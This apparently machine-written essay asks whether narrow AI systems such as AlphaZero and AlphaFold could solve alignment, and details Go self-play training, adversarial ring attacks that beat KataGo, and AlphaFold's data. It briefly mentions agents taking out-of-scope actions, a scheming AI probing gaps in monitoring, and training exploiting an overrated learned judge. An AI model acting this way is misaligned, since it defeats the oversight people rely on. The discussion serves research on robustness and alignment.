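# Whether AI alignment resembles the scientific problems that narrow AI systems have solved

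## The question and the conditions for narrow success

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, including in situations where it could do serious harm. The problem arises because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour rule by rule. They train the system through a huge number of small automatic adjustments until it does well on the tasks they have chosen, and then they have to find out how it behaves on everything else. Researchers use the word generalisation for the way learned behaviour carries over to new tasks. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, regards generalisation as the fundamental difficulty of alignment. One of his examples is an incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of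 scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings.

Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to a set of principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. A solution would need a good deal of both, because a system's makers want it to avoid many things they never thought to forbid.

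Narrow AI systems are built for one kind of task and lack general competence about people and the world. Some have produced impressive results, including three from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

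A narrow system that solved alignment would be attractive mainly because it would be fairly safe to use. A system with no model of human beings would have trouble deceiving them, and one with knowledge of only its own problem would have little ability to act outside it. The usual alternative is to have a general AI system do alignment research, which requires trusting that system before anyone has solved the problem of trusting such systems.

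In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI proposed a looser version of the idea, arguing that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields. It expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. It also acknowledged that the least capable model that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if it isn't properly aligned. OpenAI planned to use language models, which are not narrow in the strict sense, and saw an advantage in their being "preloaded" with knowledge about human values from the internet. In another announcement, it described its goal as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which is even less like AlphaFold.

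### Objective, ground truth, verifier, proxy

Four terms recur in accounts of why narrow systems succeed.

An objective is the quantity that engineers train or set a system to maximise or minimise. A satnav that looks for the quickest route has travel time as its objective.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the system's output and of the judge's opinion. If visitors at a fair guess how many sweets are in a jar, the ground truth is the number someone gets by emptying the jar and counting.

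A verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed answer. A lock, for example, is a verifier for keys. It gives its result in a second, and neither persuasion nor the way the key was made affects that result.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly, as an exam mark stands in for understanding. Optimising for a proxy tends to make it a less accurate measure of that property. A pupil who memorises past papers raises the mark without learning much, and AI training optimises its objective far harder than any pupil works to raise a mark.

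### The argument

The case against a narrow solver is short:

1. Narrow AI systems succeed on problems with a clear target and fast, reliable feedback.
2. Alignment has neither a clear target nor fast, reliable feedback.
3. Therefore no narrow AI system will solve alignment.

The conclusion does not follow, because it concerns where narrow systems cannot succeed, and the first premise describes where they do. The argument would work if the premise said that narrow systems succeed *only* on such problems. But that is a much stronger claim, and a list of past successes cannot establish it without some explanation of why narrow systems cannot solve other problems.

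The second premise can be disputed in several ways. Someone might write a formal specification of alignment, a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough for a machine to check. Researchers might also build small settings in which alignment can be scored. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one such line of work, "model organisms", in which researchers produce misbehaviour in real AI models under toy conditions where they can measure whether a remedy works. People could also do the checking. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. If so, human reviewers can serve as the verifier, though their judgments are slow and subjective.

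The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the problem will stay in its present form. People can restate a problem until a machine can work on it, as they did with protein folding. Doing the same for alignment may be the best hope for a narrow solver.

### Two published checklists

Most of the support for the first premise comes from people who have built successful systems and tried to say what their problems had in common. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, gave his version in his Nobel lecture. A slide in Hassabis (2024), *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, lists what makes a problem suitable for AI:

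- a massive combinatorial search space;
- a clear objective function, or metric, to optimise against;
- lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

The first condition is a vast space of possibilities. Such a space makes a problem hard, but it is also where a learned model helps most, provided that the space has some regular structure to learn and that the objective can steer the search. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, far too many to try one by one. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) explain the mechanism in their conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. The system first learns a model of the space from data or simulation, for instance of which Go moves are plausible. It uses that model to discard nearly all the possibilities. It then searches the rest, using the objective to tell better candidates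 from worse ones. The objective might be to win a game or to minimise the free energy of a physical system.

Hassabis presents these conditions as tests of whether a problem suits "the AI techniques we have today". This makes them a rule for choosing projects, which limits their value as evidence. If a laboratory takes on only problems with a clear objective, all its successes will be on problems of that kind.

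The other list is longer and more ambitious. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, started from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. A diet is the reverse: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this benefits the general population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it (he calls the two "proportional"), and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

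1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The list is based on how reinforcement learning works. In this form of training, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A fast, accurate check lets engineers run many rounds and get a lot of information from each. If the check is slow or noisy, they get few rounds, and the system may learn the noise.

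At first glance, alignment resembles the diet more than the Sudoku. A researcher can describe a new training method in an afternoon but may not learn until much later whether it keeps a powerful system well behaved in rare and dangerous situations. Wei points out, though, that preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code. Someone has to do this preparation, and it may not cover every answer. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players speeds up checking but leaves out other valid names.

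Wei's word "proportional" suggests a measurement, but he has none. His evidence is that most of the benchmarks (standard tests) proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. He adds that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his case, because if unverifiable tasks rarely become benchmarks, the list of solved benchmarks cannot show how AI fares on them. Pachocki, who works at a leading laboratory, provides better support. He reports that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. This is an impression without figures, but it compares both kinds of capability in the same systems. Neither this difference in speed nor Wei's law shows that unverifiable tasks are impossible for AI. The evidence supports little more than the claim that they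 are much harder, so the word "only" in the repaired first premise remains unproved.

Alignment also differs from narrow problems because a method of alignment has to work in situations that nobody has tested. Wei's favourite narrow success is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can work on questions such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Wei remarks that it doesn't matter how much such a system "overfits" to its one problem, because nobody needs it to do anything else. An alignment method that worked perfectly on every test but nowhere else would be worse than useless, because people would rely on it.

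Together, the two lists describe two ways for a machine to learn. Hassabis's list allows a system to learn from a large stock of recorded answers, even if no one can check its new answers immediately. Wei's requires a quick check but no recorded answers. A problem needs only recorded answers or a quick check, so anyone arguing against a narrow solver has to show that alignment lacks both.

Wei's first property also conflates objective truth, which is what he calls it, with agreement, which is how he defines it. Experts can agree and still be wrong. This hardly matters for most of what AI systems have done so far, because a finished proof or a won game settles the question. Much of alignment may have no such test, so agreement among judges and ground truth should be treated as separate properties.

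The same distinction applies to a forecast in Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025). Mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through proof-checking software, and programmers run AI-written code through tests. Cunningham expects similar checks to spread to all other knowledge work, so that documents come with a checklist showing that several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. If he is right, checks will soon exist for all kinds of research, including alignment. But unlike a proof checker's result, a language model's verdict that an argument is consistent is a judge's opinion and therefore a proxy, even if it is quick and inexpensive to get.

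### The easy and the hard problem of science

Both checklists start from a problem that someone has already defined. In *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) argue that most of the difficulty of science lies in defining the problem. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist specifies an input, an output and a way of comparing the output with the ground truth or a desired range, collects a large set of examples, and applies an optimisation method. They note that "easy" is relative, and the engineering can be formidable. The hard problem is to come up with the specification. This means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must respect, and usually revising both when the first attempt turns out to be the wrong problem.

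Their clearest case is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a heated metal gives off a flammable substance called phlogiston, yet lead became heavier when heated slowly. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that something in the air combines with the metal. Two centuries later, Donald Rose and Pat Langley wrote a program called STAHLp that "discovers" oxygen from two statements. The first is that mercury consists of its calx (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and the second is that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. The program combines the statements by fixed rules until it reaches a contradiction. It then looks for the revision that affects the fewest other statements, and ends up adding oxygen to the mercury at the start of the reaction.

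Battleday and Gershman object that the real work was over by the time STAHLp received its data. Most continental chemists before Lavoisier did not think air took part in chemical combinations, and they did not routinely measure it. Lavoisier had to treat air as a chemical reactant, develop equipment to measure its density, and turn the conservation of mass from a background principle into a working method of accounting. STAHLp was given two well-chosen facts from a mass of conflicting ones, with the gas already labelled. Similarly, the program AI Feynman can recover Newton's law of gravitation from a table of forces, masses, positions and the gravitational constant, but Newton first had to work out that these were the relevant quantities.

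AlphaFold belongs with these programs, on their account, because its builders set aside the question of how a protein folds and asked only for its final shape, for which they had abundant data. The example shows that a narrow system can do a great deal once people have found the right restatement of a problem, so sceptics can't rule out narrow systems for alignment just from how the problem looks today. But AlphaFold doesn't model the folding process, and biologists could accept that omission. A restatement of alignment that left out, say, how a system behaves when it believes nobody is watching would lack the part that people most need.

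Battleday and Gershman thought the algorithms of 2024 could not solve the hard problem, which here means finding the restatement, with a possible exception for an early system of language models that wrote its own machine-learning papers. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that reasoning models carry out research projects, though carrying out a project is different from choosing a worthwhile one. Earlier that year, in a conversation with Manyika, Hassabis still called asking the right question the hardest part of science and said that AI systems lacked the creativity for it. Even if a machine could find the restatement, it would hardly count as narrow, because choosing a problem draws on taste and a sense of what matters to people, as Battleday and Gershman stress. A narrow solver therefore needs a person or a more general system to restate the problem first.

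### A combined checklist

Trial and error works only if people can try again after a failure. Both published lists omit this condition, perhaps because games, proteins and proofs all meet it easily. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that people working to make AI more capable can always recover from a failure and try again, while in alignment a failure may be permanent.

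Some conditions have substitutes. A simulator can make up for scarce data, and Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. Neither list includes a substitute for the objective. The fifth row below is somewhat stricter than Wei's version, because a score can track quality well at first and stop doing so once a system has been trained hard to maximize it.

| | Condition | What to ask of a problem | Drawn from |
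|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated objective | Has anyone written down a quantity that captures what people want? | Hassabis; Battleday and Gershman |
| 2 | Agreement | Do competent people agree which solutions are good? | Wei |
| 3 | Ground truth | Can anyone learn the correct answer without relying on a judge's opinion? | Battleday and Gershman |
| 4 | Fast check at scale | Can a verifier score a candidate in seconds, and many candidates at once? | Wei |
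| 5 | Low noise | Does a better score mean a better solution, even after long training against that score? | Wei |
| 6 | Graded score | Can the check rank imperfect solutions? | Wei |
| 7 | Data or simulator | Are there many solved examples, or an accurate way to generate them? | Hassabis |
| 8 | Searchable space | Can a machine generate the candidate solutions as combinations of known parts? | Hassabis |
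| 9 | Recoverable failure | After a bad attempt, can people try again? | Comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* |

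## How game-playing systems learn from an exact score

Go meets almost every condition on the combined checklist, and engineers found ways to make up for the rest. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. That version first trained on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games, so it is a clearer example of what a machine can learn from a score.

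### One round of training

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop with four stages.

1. **The network makes a first guess.** A neural network receives a board position *s* and outputs two things. One is **p**, a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The other is *v*, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose or win. The network's internal numbers, its parameters θ, start out random, so the first guesses are worthless.

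2. **A tree search improves on the guess.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play forward from the current position. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus, roughly proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times simulations have already tried it. The bonus favours moves that look promising to the network and fades as the search explores them. When a simulation arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end, the share of simulations that went through each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**, which usually favours much stronger moves than **p**.

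3. **Self-play supplies games.** The program plays both sides, picking its moves from **π**, with some random noise so that it also tries unusual ones. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores *s*, **π** and *z* for every move.

4. **Training brings the guess closer to the search and the result.** The program adjusts θ to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

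*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. When *v* = 0.6, the term is 0.16 if the player goes on to win and 2.56 if the player loses. The second term, the cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search simulated often. If the search put 70% of its simulations on a move, that move adds about 1.61 to the loss when the network gave it a probability of 10%, but only 0.25 when the network gave it 70%. The third term discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games. Its weight *c* is only 0.0001, while the first two terms have equal weight.

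The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to train on. The program computes one training target, **π**, partly from its own estimates of *v*, so a system that trained only on **π** could reinforce its own mistakes about which moves are good. The other target, the result *z*, comes from the rules of the game, so including it keeps the training directed at winning.

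### Games, hours and results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero allows for draws (*z* = 0), uses 800 simulations per move in training, and updates a single network continually. AlphaGo Zero had replaced its network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

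| System | Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | about 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
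| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The AlphaZero figures come from the December 2017 preprint. The training times understate the computation involved, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel. The algorithm is general across board games, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so each trained system is narrow.

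Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. The larger version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, when it just played the move its network ranked highest. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of expert human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. Matching experts is a proxy for playing well, and training on that proxy does little to improve a system beyond the experts' level. An exact objective avoids this limitation, which makes it attractive to anyone who hopes that a machine will solve a problem people have not solved.

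### What the rules supply

The only domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero's makers gave it was the rules of Go, a scoring method, and the board's grid shape and symmetries. The rules provide most of what would be difficult to obtain in other domains.

Board games such as chess and Go can be simulated perfectly. A computer can work out exactly what position follows any legal move, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Simulators of physical systems are approximations, and a system that trains in one for long enough may learn to rely on the simulator's errors.

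The rules can also provide an unambiguous result for every game. Human methods of scoring Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so DeepMind trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any final position. It kept the Chinese rules for matches. A win or a loss is still a coarse signal because it doesn't show which move was the mistake. Over millions of games, however, the network learns to estimate *v* for each position, which gives it the graded score that the rules don't provide.

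Finally, a failure uses up only computing time. Every self-play game has a loser, and the early games are close to random on both sides. A proof checker can give mathematicians a similar supply of harmless failures, but alignment researchers have no such supply when they work on powerful systems. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to apply similar techniques to "other structured problems", including protein folding. The structure matters because the method needs something to play the role that the rules play in Go.

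### An opponent trained to find flaws

A system that has only played itself might be good only against opponents like itself, but there were reasons to expect Go programs to play well against others too. Self-play should expose any weakness that is easy to find, and training should then remove it. Mathematicians have also proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

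Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary by a method they call victim-play, in which it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started winning.

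The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the Tromp-Taylor rules the adversary's few scattered stones were enough to deny KataGo the points for a large area. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

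They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a deeper flaw. The adversary draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one simulation in the search), KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits per move, which can take KataGo over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

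Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would normally make a win impossible.

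### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they tested later versions of KataGo that had received more of the same extra training. Second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo learned to resist. Third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can affect each other directly. KataGo's usual network processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points,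 which its developer had suggested might explain its trouble with large rings.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, December 2023 version | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason | 91% | 512 |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
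| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari": a long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The "atari" attack won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. The win rate of another ring attack, which the research institute FAR.AI describes in *Beyond the Board*, fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. But each defence worked only against attacks KataGo had already faced, and not against the next variation, even when a human player would barely notice the difference. In the nine-round procedure, finding a new attack took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist it.

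The failure of the vision transformer suggests that network design isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent with the same strength and blind spots does little to make a program explore. They did not test methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or defences that update while an attacker is still learning. Their results are strong evidence against three natural repairs but don't show that a robust Go program is impossible.

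Later work hasn't changed this conclusion much. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the KataGo exploits among the imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs, and proposes checking such programs against exact solutions to small Go problems. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in small poker games and other settings are brittle when an adversary removes moves of its choosing, and that further training doesn't restore their performance. This is weaker evidence about self-play, because removing legal moves changes the game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) provides a closer parallel from a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the experiment had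 only one run per defence.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

A program's average-case performance is its mean expected result over some population of opponents, and its worst-case performance is its lowest expected result across all possible opponents. Self-play improves something close to average-case performance, with a population made up of the program and its recent versions. The rules of Go make each result exact, but they don't affect which opponents the program meets in training. Training on an exact objective made KataGo play excellently on average but did not guarantee good play against an opponent looking for flaws, and KataGo lost to the adversary by that same objective.

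Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the attacker can only place stones or pass. That seems right, but it matters only where alignment requires reliability in the worst case.

A weakness like KataGo's matters when something is searching for it. People who try to talk an AI system out of its rules are searching for weaknesses, and so is a scheming AI system (one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective) if it looks for gaps in the monitoring around it. Training can have the same effect without any ill intent. If engineers score a system's behaviour with a learned judge, training favours whatever behaviour the judge overrates, much as victim-play favoured positions that KataGo overrated. Such a judge is less like the rules of Go than like KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which was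 above 99% in games it was about to lose.

When failures could do great harm, a good average is also not enough, even without an adversary. A thousand tests with no failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%. That rate would be fine for a chess program but alarming for a system that has thousands of chances a day to do serious harm. Such a system needs a tiny failure rate in the situations that actually arise, which is less demanding than success in every conceivable situation.

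Average-case performance may be enough where mistakes are recoverable and nobody is searching for them. Limiting an attacker's access could also help, since the KataGo adversaries needed a vast number of practice games against an unchanging copy of the program. But it would not prevent every attack, because the human expert used the ring attack against other Go programs without practising on copies of them.

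A narrow system that proposed alignment methods could help even if most of its proposals were useless, provided that someone could recognise the good ones. But a method that people adopted for a powerful AI system would often have to meet a higher standard, and a good average score in tests would not show that it did.

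## How protein structure prediction used decades of measured answers

Go programs learn from rules that determine the winner as soon as a game ends, but confirming a single protein's structure can take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold learned instead from structures that biologists had already measured, which makes it the main example of a narrow system that succeeded without a fast way to check its answers.

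A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from the order of the amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes predicting a protein's structure from this order as a problem that had been open for more than 50 years. In principle, a computer could simulate the forces between the atoms until the chain settled into its shape, but the calculation is intractable even for proteins of moderate size, so progress depended on data.

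### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

The data came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive in which researchers have deposited measured structures since 1971. One of the main methods is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it, and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. Nuclear magnetic resonance uses the way atoms respond to a strong magnetic field to show which of them are close together. Cryo-electron microscopy reconstructs the shape from images of many frozen copies of the molecule.

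When DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, researchers had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, a tiny share of the billions of known sequences. Even at two months each, measuring them one at a time would have taken almost 17,000 years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of effort had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by the end of April 2018.

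Biologists also had an independent test. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories have just measured, or are still measuring, and have not made public. Teams therefore cannot train on those structures or choose easier proteins. They have three weeks to return predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures.

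The main CASP score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of the chain's amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions when the assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one in the way that makes this percentage largest. The other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 Å. The assessors locate each amino acid by its central carbon atom. A prediction with 60% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores about 84 out of 100. The score gives partial credit, and one badly placed stretch of chain doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction.

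Accuracy on the test improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. The large improvements came in 2018 and 2020, when DeepMind entered the first and second versions of AlphaFold.

### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other organisms. One of these databases contains 2.2 billion sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may spoil the fit unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over evolutionary time. Positions that vary together across related proteins are therefore likely to be close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about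 30 related sequences.

A neural network called the Evoformer then processes this information in 48 successive blocks. It maintains two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. The network uses attention, a mechanism in which each entry draws information from other entries, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. Every block passes information between the tables. The updates to the pair table work on triangles of positions because distances in space have to be consistent. For example, if A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 10 Å from C.

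The structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid body. All of them start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected during this process, so it can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. AlphaFold then feeds its output back through the whole network several times to refine it.

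In training, the main part of the loss compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones from many points of view:

loss ∝ Σ*ₖ* Σ*ᵢ* min(*dₖᵢ*, *c*)

For each amino acid *k*, the program lines up the two structures so that this amino acid has the same position and orientation in both. It then measures *dₖᵢ*, the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i*. The cap *c* stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. This loss also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a loss based only on distances between atoms could not do, because those distances are the same in both.

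Jumper and colleagues added to the measured data by having a trained network predict the unmeasured structures of about 350,000 sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The measured structures helped to correct the network's mistakes, as game results did for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. For each amino acid, it outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances between nearby atoms will match the measured structure. Engineers could train this score because they had measured structures to compare the predictions with. On 10,795 protein chains from after the training cut-off, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the reliable parts of a prediction and treat the rest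 with caution.

### The 2020 results and the remaining problems

In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 Å. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. CASP ranks the groups by adding up how far their GDT scores are above the average for each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold's total as 244.0 and the runner-up's as 92.1.

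CASP14 covered only 87 protein domains, the compact units into which many proteins divide. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å, which is good evidence that AlphaFold had learned something general about proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds. Jumper and colleagues write that they trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. Laboratories measure those structures under particular conditions, often with the protein packed into a crystal. For most proteins, the measured structure is a good proxy for the natural shape. It is a worse proxy for proteins that switch between several shapes, and disordered proteins have no stable shape to record. Ordinary proteins also flex, and *Estimation of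 Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* points out that this makes the measured positions, and therefore the GDT scores, less exact than they look.

AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts proteins together with their partners, including DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in steps. AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures, and it sometimes gives a disordered region a plausible shape that the region does not have. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which generates a range of shapes for one protein. They trained it on simulations of moving molecules and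 measurements of protein stability as well as on static structures, because the Protein Data Bank contains little information about motion.

### The work that came before the training

The main training of AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, but it depended on half a century of earlier work. Biologists had settled on a question with a definite answer, which in Battleday and Gershman's terms was the hard part. They had also measured the answers, put them in a shared archive and built a blind test. Rothman's *Starting at Go* (2023) also credits decades of structural biology and the gradual development of statistical methods based on evolution.

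The measured answers made the problem learnable, but DeepMind's engineering also mattered a great deal. Competing teams had access to the same archive and the same kinds of sequence data, yet the best of them had a median error nearly three times AlphaFold's.

### GNoME and the calculated crystal

In November 2023, DeepMind announced results in a field where answers are harder to confirm. GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) searches for inorganic crystals that should be stable. Chemists call a crystal stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall proportions of elements has lower energy. They call the set of lowest-energy compounds the convex hull.

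*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop similar to self-play. GNoME generates candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts their energies. The promising ones are checked with density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of approximating a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. The DFT results become training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network selected were stable according to DFT, up from less than 6%. The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. Many were no longer stable when compared with the other new structures, which left 381,000 new stable crystals. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

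Unlike AlphaFold, GNoME could score new candidates without a laboratory, using DFT calculations. But these calculations are a proxy for whether chemists can make the compound. They treat crystals as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, while chemists typically make such compounds at high temperatures, where similar elements tend to mix at random. In a solid mixture of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms share the same set of sites in no fixed pattern. A calculation that gives each element its own sites can describe a crystal that seems new but would turn out in the laboratory to be a known disordered one.

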